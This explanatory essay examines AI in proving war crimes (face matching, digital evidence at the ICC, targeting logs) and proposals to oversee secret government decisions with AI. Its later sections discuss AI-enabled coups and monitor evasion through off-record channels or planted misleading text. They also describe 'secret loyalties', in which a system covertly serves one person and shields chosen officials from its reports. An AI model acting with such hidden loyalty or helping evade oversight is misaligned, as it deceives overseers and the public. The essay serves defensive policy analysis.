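Suppose a colonel's brigade has shelled a town for a month and hit its hospitals several times. To help prove that the colonel had effective control of the brigade, investigators can use software to extract names, ranks, units and dates from captured files, build a chart of who reported to whom, and group orders that seem to carry the same signature. Phone records can show that the colonel called the artillery commander before each attack, and location data can place both phones at the command post. But a chart shows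 only formal authority. A militia that belongs to the brigade on paper may in practice obey a local warlord, and an aide may have stamped the colonel's signature. Orders that troops visibly carried out are better evidence of control.

For knowledge, software can look for patterns. If 1 percent of the town's buildings belong to hospitals and shells hit 20 buildings at random, the chance of four or more hits on hospitals is

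P = 1 − Σ C(20, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.00004

where k runs from 0 to 3. That is about 1 in 23,000, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Other innocent explanations remain, such as an enemy gun next to the largest hospital. Investigators who search a thousand towns for the most suspicious pattern will also sometimes find one that arose by chance.

Even a clear pattern only suggests that somebody aimed at hospitals. To show that the colonel had notice, prosecutors need evidence that reports reached headquarters. Software can put the reports and attacks in order, and might find that a damage report arrived after the second hit and that the shelling continued for three weeks. It cannot establish what the colonel believed. The colonel may have dismissed the report as enemy propaganda or never opened it. Judges have to infer belief from conduct and circumstances, but under the "should have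 known" standard, an unopened report isn't always an excuse.

Wells suggests that AI could search records of attacks, troop movements and orders for connections that people would miss. The suggestion is reasonable, but Wells does not describe a trial in which AI found such connections.

The third element depends least on data. A program can search disciplinary files for investigations, warnings and transfers, but a lack of records may only mean that somebody destroyed them. Someone also has to decide what the commander could reasonably have done. In 2016 the ICC convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician and militia leader, over murders, rapes and looting by troops he had sent to the Central African Republic. It was the court's first conviction for command responsibility. The appeal judges overturned it two years later, largely because they thought the trial court had misjudged what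 Bemba could have done about troops in another country.

### Putting a name to a face

Prosecutors may also need to identify the soldiers in a video before they can work out whose troops they were. Facial recognition software turns a face into a list of numbers and compares it with the lists for photographs in a database. A common measure of similarity is

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

where a and b are the two lists. The program returns the photographs that score above a chosen threshold, or simply the closest ones.

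Searching a bigger database makes it more likely that the right person is in it, but also brings in more strangers who look similar:

expected false matches = number of people searched × false-match rate

In a database of 10 million people, a false-match rate of one in a million means that each search would match about 10 strangers. If the suspect is in the database too, roughly one match in 11 is right; otherwise, all the matches are wrong. Checking them by eye helps less than one might expect, because the software has picked out the strangers who look most like the suspect.

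In tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the best face recognition programs miss the right person in fewer than 1 percent of searches when both pictures are clear portraits. Blur, poor light and odd angles raise the error rate. In 2019 the institute reported that many programs made false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. Nobody seems to have published comparable error rates for battlefield footage, in which soldiers wear helmets and stand far from the camera.

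The best-known wartime use of facial recognition is in Ukraine. The US company Clearview AI had set up more than 200 free accounts for five Ukrainian government agencies by the spring of 2022, according to The Insider's *Logging a war*. Ukrainians used facial recognition to identify dead Russian soldiers, find their social media accounts and contact their relatives. As with the Syrian files, a mistaken match could give a family false news of a death.

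A wrong match can be just as serious for a suspect. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams after software matched his old driving licence photograph to a blurry image of a shoplifter. They held him for about 30 hours. Williams could at least show that he was someone else, but a soldier whom software wrongly links to a massacre may live in a country that will not cooperate with the investigation, and may hear of the accusation only after strangers have posted his name and address. Investigators should treat a match as a lead until independent evidence, such as a tattoo, a voice recording or a unit roster, supports it.

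### How judges test a digital file

The ICC has no special rules for digital evidence. Both sides can submit almost anything, and the judges usually wait until the end of the trial to decide how much weight to give it. This avoids long arguments over each file, but lawyers may not learn until the judgment why a video failed to persuade the judges.

A party relying on the clip of the metal canister that the woman in the besieged town posted to Telegram must show that it is authentic, meaning that it is what the party claims it is. The archive's hash and chain of custody help, but they only cover the time since the archive saved the file. The judges will also want to know who filmed the clip, where and when, and whether other evidence supports it.

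The Berkeley Protocol is the main guide to preparing online material for use as evidence. The UN human rights office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, first published it in 2020. Under the protocol, investigators should save a video along with its web address, the page's source code, a capture of the whole page, any metadata, the file's hash, and a record of who collected it and when. They should then check the source, the technical data and the content separately. A new account, metadata that gives the wrong month, or a street that doesn't exist would each be a reason to doubt the video. The protocol does not bind any court, so judges may reject a file even if investigators followed it.

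The ICC has ruled on this kind of evidence only a few times. The cases below come from *New evidence, new challenges* (McDermott, Hausknecht and Liefgreen, 2026).

| ICC case | Digital evidence | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Al Mahdi, 2016 | Video of the destruction of cultural sites in Mali | He pleaded guilty, so the defence never challenged it |
| Al Werfalli, 2017 | Online videos that appeared to show his part in executions in Libya | Judges issued an arrest warrant, but he died before any trial |
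| Al Hassan, 2024 | Journalists' videos from Mali | Judges put great weight on independent corroboration |
| Yekatom and Ngaïssona, 2025 | Facebook messages | Judges required proof of who had sent them, beyond who owned the account |
| Abd-Al-Rahman, 2025 | Testimony from a Facebook expert | Judges did not rely on it, because lawyers had questioned the expert about material that they had not properly introduced |

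The Yekatom and Ngaïssona ruling could matter a great deal for linking crimes to commanders. A call record shows that two phones connected, but not who was holding them. A program that maps a command network from accounts and phone numbers therefore maps accounts and phones, and prosecutors need other evidence to show who used each one.

### What the defence can examine

Defendants have a right to see the evidence that prosecutors plan to use and any material in the prosecution's possession that might help clear them. Sorting software makes it harder to disclose the helpful material. If a detector picks out 4,000 videos from an archive of 3 million, a video that would help the defence may be among the ones nobody watched. One ICC judge whom McDermott and colleagues interviewed imagined an organisation that receives 15,000 videos, passes 1,000 to the prosecutor, and then hears from defence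 lawyers who want to see the rest. The prosecutor wouldn't have them, and the defence might not have the staff to watch them.

The defence also needs to know how the software works and how often it is wrong. Courts have sometimes accepted evidence without being told how it was produced. The United States gave the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia aerial and satellite images of mass graves near Srebrenica on the condition that nobody discuss in court how it had made them. But investigators could check the images by digging at the places they showed, and sworn testimony and remains from the graves supported them. A commander's lawyers have no similar physical check on a program's conclusion that their client "probably" controlled a militia.

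Wells cites two answers to this problem from Paul Grimm, a former US federal judge, and colleagues. Under the first, a party offering AI evidence must disclose enough about the system's training, development and operation for the judge and the other side to evaluate it. Under the second, judges do not need to understand every detail if independent testing has shown that the system works for the task. The second approach is more practical with large neural networks, but it depends on test conditions that resemble those in the case. For example, good results on studio recordings in standard Arabic would be weak evidence of how well a program transcribes a shouted radio message in dialect.

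### Fakes, and real videos that people call fake

People can fabricate evidence without AI. In 2022 fighters from Russia's Wagner Group buried about a dozen bodies near a base in Mali that French troops had just left, while social media accounts blamed the French. A French drone had filmed the burial, and the footage exposed the hoax. Wells points out that it may also be evidence of a war crime, because the fighters mistreated the dead.

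A deepfake detector would not have helped in that case, because the bodies and the pictures of them were real. It also wouldn't catch genuine videos with false captions, such as the footage from Syria that one television channel presented as Ukrainian. Working out the location and date can expose a false caption, and a witness or a second camera can help with a staged scene. Detectors can help with synthetic video, but their results are also machine outputs with error rates, and a detector trained on older fakes may miss newer ones.

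Convincing fakes also make it easier to deny real evidence, which the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call the "liar's dividend". *Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence*, by Jenkins, Lamers James and Hausknecht, reports no attempts to dismiss real evidence as fake in cases about mass atrocities. It lists a few in other kinds of case, including the trial of Guy Reffitt, who took part in the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, but none succeeded. The paper dates from around the spring of 2025, and making a convincing fake has become much easier since then.

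### What judges and mock jurors worry about

McDermott and colleagues interviewed 12 ICC judges between October 2022 and March 2025. Eleven were serving at the time, on a court that normally has 18 judges. The judges valued phone videos because investigators often can't reach the scene, and because witnesses forget things and are expensive to bring to The Hague. Almost all of them raised the issue of who had made a recording. One called the source "the first port of call" in judging whether a recording is reliable. Another thought it "dangerous" to rely on a single item as direct evidence.

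The judges did not regard AI as a major threat to this kind of evidence, although they wanted more training. They may have become more worried since then, because video generators have improved so much. Interviews also record what judges think they do, which may differ from what they actually do. An experiment could test this by giving different judges the same case with and without a particular video, or with a stronger or weaker expert, and comparing their verdicts.

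In September 2023 the TRUE project, which studies trust in recordings made by ordinary people, staged a fictional criminal trial around a real video of an air strike in Yemen and showed a recording of the trial to mock jurors. According to Swansea University, the video appeared to show a second strike landing while rescuers tried to free someone from rubble. Bellingcat had verified the video, but nobody knew for certain who had filmed it, so the defence argued that jurors should not rely on it.

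Jenkins and colleagues report that the jurors generally accepted the video as authentic because they trusted the experts. They argued less about deepfakes than about whether the evidence was strong enough to prove the defendant guilty, and some hesitated to rely on the video because the person who filmed it couldn't testify. The judges had a similar concern about sources. But this was a single fictional case, and at the ICC professional judges decide without a jury.

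Trusting experts makes sense only if courts can tell who is an expert. *Judge and Jury Perceptions of Open Source Evidence*, a chapter that draws on interviews with international judges and on the mock trial, finds that judges and jurors both regard expert testimony as crucial but that it is unclear who qualifies. Open-source investigators have no standard qualification, and they often work in groups, so there may be no single person who can answer for the whole analysis.

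Warning judges about fakes could lead them to reject more genuine evidence, which would help a guilty commander. In a separate experiment by Jenkins and colleagues, people who received feedback on how well they had spotted deepfakes became more suspicious of later videos but no better at telling real from fake.

### What convictions have rested on

No court seems to have based a war crimes conviction on an AI system's conclusion. Courts have admitted material that AI helped to find or analyse, but Wells says there is "little record" of data derived from AI in trials for international crimes.

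The most instructive case is that of Klim Kerzhaev, a Russian company commander. In June 2022 a Ukrainian reconnaissance drone filmed an attack on a couple's car near Izium. Russian soldiers then threw the injured husband into a roadside ditch. After Ukraine retook the area, police interviewed the victims and witnesses, examined the site and collected shell casings. They also searched intercepted phone calls and found some in which a soldier told his wife and a friend that he had killed a man that day. The circumstances he described matched the video, although the husband had survived. Information from a prisoner of war helped identify the caller as Kerzhaev, whose unit had been in that exact area.

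A Ukrainian court convicted him in his absence of attempted murder and cruel treatment of civilians, and sentenced him to 15 years. The drone recorded the crime, and the calls and the prisoner's information linked him to it. Software could have shortened the search through the calls, but Wells doesn't report that it did. The charges concerned the attack itself, so the court did not have to decide what a distant superior knew, and no such case has yet tested AI analysis of what a general knew.

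### More evidence, less willingness to share it

Ukraine's army handed over the drone footage because it wanted Kerzhaev in court. Wells mainly argues that military AI will make such evidence more plentiful and potentially more useful, but also harder to obtain and use at trial.

Armies now record far more of what happens in battle, and software can go through material that people would never get to. For example, much of what US forces collected in Afghanistan from 2001 onward remains untranslated. Military systems can also be used to look for crimes directly. Ukraine's battlefield system, DELTA, already includes a map layer of damaged and destroyed cultural sites.

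Armies have new reasons for secrecy. When an AI system combines thousands of scraps of information, nobody can be sure which of them matter, so a cautious official will protect them all. Sharing a file could also reveal how the system works or expose the file to hackers, who broke into the ICC's systems in 2023. NATO also has no policy for sharing drone footage with police, although it has policies for sharing fingerprints and other biometric data.

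Someone has to explain in court how the evidence was produced. Wells considers a scenario in which a single AI system, using data from other AI sensors, steers a drone and controls when it films, then sharpens the pictures and perhaps runs facial recognition on them. It is possible that no human watched any of this. Several experts could each explain one part of the process, but nobody has tried that in practice. Judges might reject such evidence because it is unfamiliar, or trust it too readily because a computer produced it (automation bias).

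Wells tentatively thinks that courts can overcome most of these problems. This view is most convincing for crimes by an enemy, because governments sometimes release secret intelligence to embarrass an opponent, as the United States and Britain did before Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. They have much less reason to release evidence against their own officers.

### What a targeting log could prove

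A targeting system's audit log may hold the best evidence of what a commander was told. It could record when the system proposed a target, the date of the satellite image displayed, any warning on the screen, who opened the file and for how long, and who approved the strike. Investigators could then sometimes establish what an officer was shown without relying on the officer's memory.

The strike on the school in Minab shows why this could matter. Senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets in Iran (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). The software, made by the US company Palantir, combines military data and helps staff plan strikes. In March, Central Command would not tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether AI had played any part in the strike. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in a letter whether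 Maven had identified the school as a target, Air Force Times reports. They had to ask because they could not look at the log themselves.

Outsiders have had to rely on conflicting leaks. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people using outdated information. Seven months later, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Maven software had recommended the site. Both accounts could be true, since software that draws on an old database will recommend old targets. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said he believed a human had made the final decision. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October. Amnesty International wants investigators to examine how AI may have been used at every step and to make the results public.

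Even a complete log from Maven might not settle who was at fault. According to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises, an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the note and the military's computer systems didn't exchange information. Maven's log might therefore show only that no warning appeared. To find out who knew about the changes, investigators would also need records from the system that held the note.

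GIJN's *Guide to Investigating Tech and AI in Modern Warfare* recommends that journalists trace the "chain of systems" behind a strike, meaning the companies and networks that made it technically possible, as well as the chain of command that authorised it. It also warns that many wartime records, such as WhatsApp messages, may already be gone.

An army that is under investigation has an obvious reason to lose or edit its own log. Hashes offer a partial remedy. Each new hash can cover both the latest entry and the hash before it:

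hₙ = SHA-256(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If the army deposits the latest hash with an outside body every day, it cannot later change an old entry without changing every hash that follows. The outside body learns nothing about the targets, because a hash does not reveal the text it was made from. Depositing hashes does not stop an officer from giving the real order by phone, or the army from refusing to hand over the log.

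A log can also give a false impression of human control. Maven reportedly suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. One officer reviewing them all without a break would have had less than a minute and a half for each, though many people presumably shared the work. Logs could show how long each file was open, but an officer's approval after eight seconds may have been a formality or may have followed an hour of work by colleagues on the same target.

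When people and software share a decision, the people's fault can also fall short of what criminal law requires. The ICC treats an attack on civilians as a war crime only if the attacker meant to direct it at them. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that the failure to take precautions was so obvious that those who chose the target could hardly deny intending such an attack or accepting the risk of one. Semafor's account suggests otherwise, because reviewers with only old information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had committed war crimes, but Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case.

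Command responsibility would not fill this gap. Article 28 makes a commander answer for crimes by subordinates, and a computer program is not a subordinate who can commit one. If the analyst, the database staff and the approving officer each made an honest mistake, there may be no crime for their commander to have prevented. A log full of earlier mistakes would show that the commander should have distrusted the system, but not that the commander knew soldiers were committing crimes. The ICC may never consider the question in this case, because neither the United States nor Iran belonged to the court when the missile hit the school.

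## Reviewing secret decisions and the use of force with AI

Members of Congress had to write to the Pentagon to ask whether its software had picked out the school in Minab. Outsiders have to ask about most other secret decisions too, and few people have the clearance to review them. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves secret surveillance, has 11 judges, who also hear cases in ordinary federal courts. The UK Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members. Neither body could read more than a tiny part of what the agencies it oversees write each day.

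Limits on secret powers have therefore also depended, less formally, on officials who sometimes refuse unlawful orders or carry them out so slowly that someone else has time to intervene.

### When soldiers refuse

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Two commanders later testified that they had disobeyed orders to drag lawmakers out. The lawmakers voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it before dawn. The refusals probably prevented a greater catastrophe, according to *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, an article from Forethought, a research institute that studies AI strategy.

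Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check. Even a dictator needs soldiers, clerks and engineers, and each of them can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. Sufficiently capable AI could replace them, and a leader could insist on systems that obey one person. The leader could plausibly justify this on the grounds that the head of state is often also the formal head of the armed forces. The leader could then carry out an illegal order without the thousands of willing people it once required.

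The argument assumes AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, including robots that can fully replace soldiers. A weaker version could apply much sooner. If software replaces 50 analysts in a surveillance office, there are 50 fewer people who might notice that all the targets are opposition politicians.

Human refusal is also an unreliable check. Davidson and colleagues count more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and each time enough people went along with the plotters. In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, on AXRP, Davidson cites the political scientist Naunihal Singh's finding that soldiers mostly side with whoever they expect to win, which is why plotters seize radio stations and announce that they have already succeeded. Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent, but called the number "very made up".

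### Four ways to replace the missing check

Several proposals would use AI to restore some of the scrutiny that AI might remove. They differ in what they record and who could act on the records.

| Proposal | What it records | Who reads the record | What outsiders learn | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI watchers | Leaders' communications | Software | Serious misconduct only | Human overseers, whom the proposal leaves undefined |
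| Mandatory logs with automatic flags | What officials ask government AI to do, and what it does | Other AI systems, then an oversight body | Suspicious activity | A court or legislative committee |
| Record-review tools | Inputs, outputs and tool use behind a decision that AI helped to make | Authorised reviewers, with AI's help | Nothing, unless the reviewers publish it | The oversight body, under its existing powers |
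| Law-following AI | Nothing, unless someone adds a log | Nobody | Nothing, unless someone adds a log | The AI system, by refusing |

Nobody appears to have published a test of any of them on a government's real secret decisions.

### A watcher that reads everything and reports little

Few leaders would let a human inspector read all their messages. The idea behind AI watchers is that leaders might accept software that reads everything but reports only serious misconduct, such as a bribe or an order to falsify intelligence. Its reports would go to human overseers and contain as little private material as possible. The watcher could not block decisions or give orders.

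Human evaluators would test the watcher without seeing the leader's messages. They could give it invented ones, some describing crimes and others merely embarrassing matters, such as an affair, an illness or a secret negotiation. A good watcher would report only the crimes. The evaluators would also have to confirm that the office was running the version they had tested. Davidson and colleagues recommend storing a hash of the model in several safe places and regularly comparing it with the model in use, and that check would work here.

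Supporters hope that such systems could one day make an organisation 99.99 percent reliable at avoiding corruption, but no measurement supports that figure. Someone also has to decide which misconduct is serious enough to flag. If only crimes count, the system will miss a president who legally promises a donor an ambassadorship. Including "abuse of power" would require the software to make political judgements that divide judges and voters.

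Aligned News' *V for Verify*, a newsletter essay, proposes much wider disclosure. Officials' financial transactions would be made public in real time, their meeting logs after 24 hours and their communications after 30 days, while classified material would follow the usual schedule. Anyone seeking personal data would need approval from a federal judge, an inspector general, a civil liberties board, a citizen jury and the person whose data it is. That last requirement would let suspects block requests for their own data. Publishing communications would also expose everyone who had written to an official in confidence. A watcher that read the communications without publishing them would avoid that problem, but when it reported nothing, the public would have to trust that there was nothing to report.

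### Four false alarms a day

Suppose people in a president's office send and receive 4,000 messages a day, and the watcher wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the innocent ones. That makes four false alarms a day, or 1,460 a year. If 12 messages a year contain evidence of serious misconduct and the watcher flags nine of them, fewer than 1 percent of its flags are right. A reviewer who dismissed every flag without reading the message would be right more than 99 percent of the time.

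Reviewing the flags from one office would still be manageable. If a reviewer needs two hours per flag to read the surrounding conversation and ask for an explanation, they can handle four flags in a working day. The table shows the results if a government monitors 50 such offices.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day, one office | False alarms a day, 50 offices | Reviewers on duty each day for 50 offices |
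|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 2,000 | 500 |
| 0.1% | 4 | 200 | 50 |
| 0.01% | 0.4 | 20 | 5 |

Fifty reviewers with the highest clearances would be a large team for most oversight bodies. A second model could screen the flags first, but it would also discard some correct ones, and similar models tend to make similar mistakes. Every false alarm that reaches a reviewer also exposes an innocent message. Over a four-year term, reviewers would read more than 5,800 innocent messages from a single office, so even "limited disclosure" would give them a good picture of the president's private life.

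The watcher's recall is harder to establish. It is 75 percent in this example only because the example specifies how many bad messages there were, which nobody would know in a real office. Evaluators could read a random sample of the unflagged messages, but that would sacrifice the privacy the watcher is supposed to protect. It would also tell them little. If they read n messages and find no misconduct, they can be about 95 percent confident that the true share is below

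3 / n

After a check of 3,000 messages finds no bad ones, the upper limit on the share of bad messages is 0.1 percent. The office handles 1.46 million messages a year, so as many as 1,460 bad ones could still have gone undetected.

Testing the monitor on invented messages avoids the privacy problem. If it catches 180 of 200 invented bribes, its recall on invented bribes is about 90 percent. But real conspirators may write only "same arrangement as last time", and an evaluator who has never seen their messages won't know how to imitate them.

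### Logs of what government AI does

Forethought proposes a narrower system that would not monitor leaders' private conversations. US agencies would have to log their use of AI comprehensively, and the logs would legally be federal records, which officials may not destroy at will. Software would flag suspicious behaviour by the AI systems to an oversight body, ideally something like the surveillance court or a congressional committee.

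Suppose an official asks an AI agent for the tax records of 40 people who attended a protest. The agent's log would record the request, the official's identity, the databases searched and the results. An auditing program might flag the request because it has no case number. Committee staff could then ask the agency for an explanation. The agency may have a good one, such as a fraud case that happens to involve several protesters. If it doesn't, the committee can call witnesses or cut the agency's budget, and a court can refuse the next warrant.

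The flag has to bypass the agency's leadership, because otherwise the person who gave the order might decide what happens to the flag. AI companies can't easily do this monitoring instead because, as Forethought points out, government contracts often forbid them to keep any data about how officials use their systems.

Forethought argues that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than people because they write out their reasoning and leave records automatically, whereas a private conversation between officials may leave none. But researchers have found that a model's written reasoning can leave out things that influenced its answer, so the record of what the system did is better evidence than its explanation. A war-crimes court could use a targeting log, for example, to establish which warnings an officer saw.

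Supporters could try to attach such rules to the defence and intelligence bills that Congress passes every year. Forethought also wants national security whistleblowers to be able to speak to Congress, and wants the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to have more capacity to examine secret uses of AI. More auditors may matter as much as the software, since a committee with no staff free to investigate automatic flags would gain little from them.

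OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, promised $5 million over the following year in training, technical support and credits for its products in an August 2026 announcement, *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*. It also plans to pilot tools that would help authorised reviewers reconstruct how AI affected a government decision. The tools would work with other companies' models "where feasible". The oversight bodies would keep control of the evidence and findings, and only authorised officials could see them.

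The $5 million is a small sum. It would pay for 25 cleared reviewers for one year if each cost $200,000, and OpenAI is giving part of it as credits. OpenAI also sells AI for national security work, so its tools could help review decisions that its own models influenced. Leaving the evidence and findings with the oversight bodies is a sensible response to this conflict of interest, but the tools might still be less likely to find mistakes in OpenAI's models than in a competitor's.

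OpenAI says it will judge the initiative partly by whether the public has stronger reasons to trust government AI. That will be hard to show if the findings stay secret. A committee could publish totals, such as how many decisions it reviewed and how many broke the rules, without revealing any of the cases.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Logs help only after someone has given an order. Law-following AI would refuse to carry out an unlawful order, as the Korean commanders did. Developers would write this rule into a model specification, a document that describes how a model should behave, and train the model to follow it.

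Some cases are easy to judge, such as an order to fire on a parliament. But in a constitutional crisis, the president and the supreme court may each say that the other is breaking the law. An AI system may also lack the facts it needs. If it reviews an order to block the doors of a building, it may not know that legislators are trying to get inside to vote. A careful plotter could divide an illegal plan into steps that each look lawful, and some useful preparations for a coup may not be illegal. Davidson and colleagues therefore want AI companies to have models refuse individual requests and also to review patterns of use across many sessions.

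Conflicting instructions could be just as dangerous. In one of their scenarios, a government hurries to replace soldiers with robots during a confrontation with a rival power. Developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which takes priority, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders.

In the AXRP interview, Davidson suggests that an AI system could predict how Supreme Court judges would rule if they were acting in good faith, a condition meant to cover the case where the judges have joined a coup. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, worries that the law could become too hard to break. The United States began with an illegal rebellion, and a military that always enforced the letter of the law would have crushed it. Davidson concedes the point and adds that once a country automates its military, the software will contain some answer to such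 questions whether or not anyone has chosen it.

Refusal may also not be enough. Davidson says that a plotter could succeed with 10 percent of a country's military AI if the rest did nothing during the crisis. Inaction helped in Seoul because Yoon needed the soldiers to act, but it would not stop a plotter who already had enough obedient machines. Davidson and colleagues therefore also want to divide control of military AI so that no single person commands enough of it for a coup. Large operations could require approval from several officers, and a court might have a veto. Governments could also buy from several suppliers and fit the machines with remote off-switches that don't depend on the AI's judgement.

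An AI system designed to refuse illegal orders could get soldiers killed if it wrongly refused even one lawful order in a thousand, and their commanders would press for looser rules. No one has shown how often such a system would refuse lawful orders in combat, or how often someone could talk it into obeying an illegal one.

### What body cameras have shown

Automated review of police body-camera footage is the closest existing practice to these proposals. Cameras produce far more video than supervisors can watch. In a year-long trial in London, 814 officers recorded 12,212 hours of it, according to *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026). Watching it all would take one person about seven years of full-time work. Officers in the trial said that prosecutors and investigators often couldn't view the footage.

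The US company Truleo sells software that searches the speech in these recordings for key words and phrases. It flags professional and risky conduct and keeps a running report card on each officer, according to CBS News' *Aurora Police Department getting new AI system to review bodycam footage*. Researchers have tested the software in randomised trials, which is rare for systems that monitor officials.

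*Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (Adams, McLean and Alpert, 2026) reports trials in two large US agencies. A press release reposted as Stirm Group's *Study* identifies them as Aurora, Colorado, with 220 officers, and Richland County, South Carolina, with 180 deputies. In the department under a consent decree, a court-enforced agreement to reform, officers showed significantly less substandard professionalism. In the other agency, which had no such outside oversight, highly professional interactions became more common. Adams and colleagues call the results "mixed but positive".

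The figure that received the most attention was a 57 percent fall in profanity, insults, threats and inappropriate language over six months in Aurora. The Denver Post's *Aurora police ended AI review of body cameras* took it from an executive summary of the research. By the time the figure appeared, the city had let its one-year, $250,000 contract lapse.

*AI, body‐worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers* reports weaker results from a six-month trial in the police departments of Apache Junction and Casa Grande, Arizona. Arnold Ventures, which funded the research, lists the state's Department of Public Safety as a third participant on its page *A Process and Outcome Evaluation of Automated Body Worn Camera Review Technology*, but the published study covers only the two cities. Officers whose footage Truleo analyzed were more likely to earn high professionalism ratings,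 but the difference was not statistically significant. Use of force fell significantly in Apache Junction. It also fell in some analyses of both departments together, but those results were sensitive to corrections for testing many outcomes at once.

Together, the trials are decent evidence that officers speak more politely when they know software is analyzing their speech, but much weaker evidence that they use less force. In Arizona, Truleo's software also produced the professionalism ratings, so officers could have raised their ratings by learning which phrases it scores highly. None of these results shows that the software can uncover a crime an officer is trying to hide.

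A project in New York comes closer to outside oversight, because a federal court approved it. In 2013 the court ruled that the city's police were stopping people unconstitutionally, and it appointed a monitor. In *What Can AI Tell Us About NYPD Street Stops?*, Voigt, Camp and colleagues (2026) transcribed body-camera audio and trained models to recognise when an encounter had become a stop that legally requires reasonable suspicion. Officers should document these stops but don't always do so.

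The University of Michigan's *AI analysis of police body-camera footage raises Constitutional concerns, racial disparities* reports that reviewers could find over half of the undocumented stops identified by manual audits by watching the quarter of the footage that AI models ranked as most suspicious. A random quarter would contain about a quarter of those stops, so the models roughly doubled what reviewers found for the same effort. That is useful, but reviewers would still have missed nearly half of the known cases. The researchers could estimate the share of cases found only because people had already audited the recordings by hand, and an AI monitor in a president's office would be designed to avoid that kind of human review.

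The same project found patterns that no single recording could show. Officers asking for consent to a search followed the wording in the department's guide in only 3.2 percent of encounters. They also used more commands, casual language and profanity with Black and Hispanic people than with white people. People can use analysis like this to hold a department's leaders to account for its training and habits without scoring each officer.

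Software that analyses video as well as sound is less reliable. Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* describes a test of 12 models on clips from 185 hours of public footage. The best correctly identified what was happening in one-minute clips about 77 percent of the time. The 12 models included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now old, and the researchers did not test the products that police departments buy.

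Mustafa and Husain, of the University of Surrey, tested newer systems on 27 British recordings totaling 118 minutes. Their best system combined several models. It attributed 27.7 percent of utterances to the wrong person, and 13.6 percent of the events it reported had no support in the recording. The recordings came mostly from news reports and were harder than routine footage. A reviewer of secret decisions would still have to take such errors seriously, because an invented order or a threat attributed to the wrong officer could end a career.

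Police control body camera footage in most places. Umansky and Farooq found in *How Police Have Undermined the Promise of Body Cameras* (2023) that departments routinely refuse to release recordings, even when officers kill someone. Seattle stopped using Truleo, an AI system that analyzes the footage, after critics warned that it could increase government surveillance (Axios, *Seattle police stop using AI system to analyze bodycam footage*, 2023). Their concern was reasonable, since an officer's camera mostly films other people. *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*, a civil liberties evaluation of Truleo, recommends independent testing and democratic approval before police use such software.

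### Talk moves off the record

Officials who know that software reads their messages can use other channels. In March 2025, senior US officials discussed air strikes on Yemen in a group on the messaging app Signal, with some messages set to delete themselves. Software monitoring the government's email system would have missed the discussion. The public found out because one of the officials had added a journalist to the group by mistake. Officers can also avoid being filmed, as one did during the police raid in Rio by leaving his camera outside.

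Supporters of AI watchers suggest requiring officials to use designated AI systems for the decisions where misconduct is most likely. A government could even make orders invalid unless they pass through the recorded system. Logs of AI use are harder to avoid than logs of conversation, because instructions to an AI agent must be in a form that a computer can store. But an official could still run an unlogged model on a private computer or give human subordinates unrecorded orders in person.

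Leaders also have little reason to agree to any of this. Davidson and colleagues reply that nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power, so even powerful people benefit from rules that stop everyone. This argument is more convincing to a party that expects to lose the next election than to a president who expects to control the AI systems. Forethought points to opportunities when the balance of power changes, such as after an opposition victory in Congress or a scandal. For example, the 1978 law that created the surveillance court followed a Senate investigation of abuses by the intelligence agencies.

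Davidson and colleagues accept that a determined leader could later remove many of the safeguards. They hope that most potential plotters are opportunists who would try to seize power only if it were already easy. They also think that a government would find it harder to change terms in suppliers' contracts on its own. Nobody can test either claim until a crisis occurs.

Someone who knows that a language model reads every message can include text meant to mislead it. A more serious danger is a secret loyalty, in which the people who build a system train it to serve one person while it appears to serve everyone. Such a system could report every minister's crimes except those of the ministers it protected. Evaluators who test it with invented messages might never find the fault, because they wouldn't know whose names to include.

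Davidson and colleagues want independent auditors to have access to a model's internal workings, its training data and, ideally, the code used to train it. In the AXRP interview, Davidson suggests having two companies build their systems separately and check each other's for secret loyalties. The systems could also monitor each other in use. For example, one company's system could control a military robot while the other's could shut the robot down. This would make a secret loyalty much harder to exploit, provided the two companies are about equally capable and haven't trained their models on the same compromised data. It would also double the number of companies with access to state secrets.

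Vendors can have more ordinary interests in what a monitoring system reports. *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports* (Stanley, 2026) discusses products that draft police reports from body-camera audio, such as Axon's Draft One. Axon also makes the Taser, so it could benefit from drafts that leave out a Taser's failure or describe its use favourably. Stanley, who works for the American Civil Liberties Union, describes this incentive but does not show that Axon has acted on it. Aurora's police chief had worked for Truleo before the city bought its software. He told CBS News that the discussions had started earlier and that he had given up his stake in the company.

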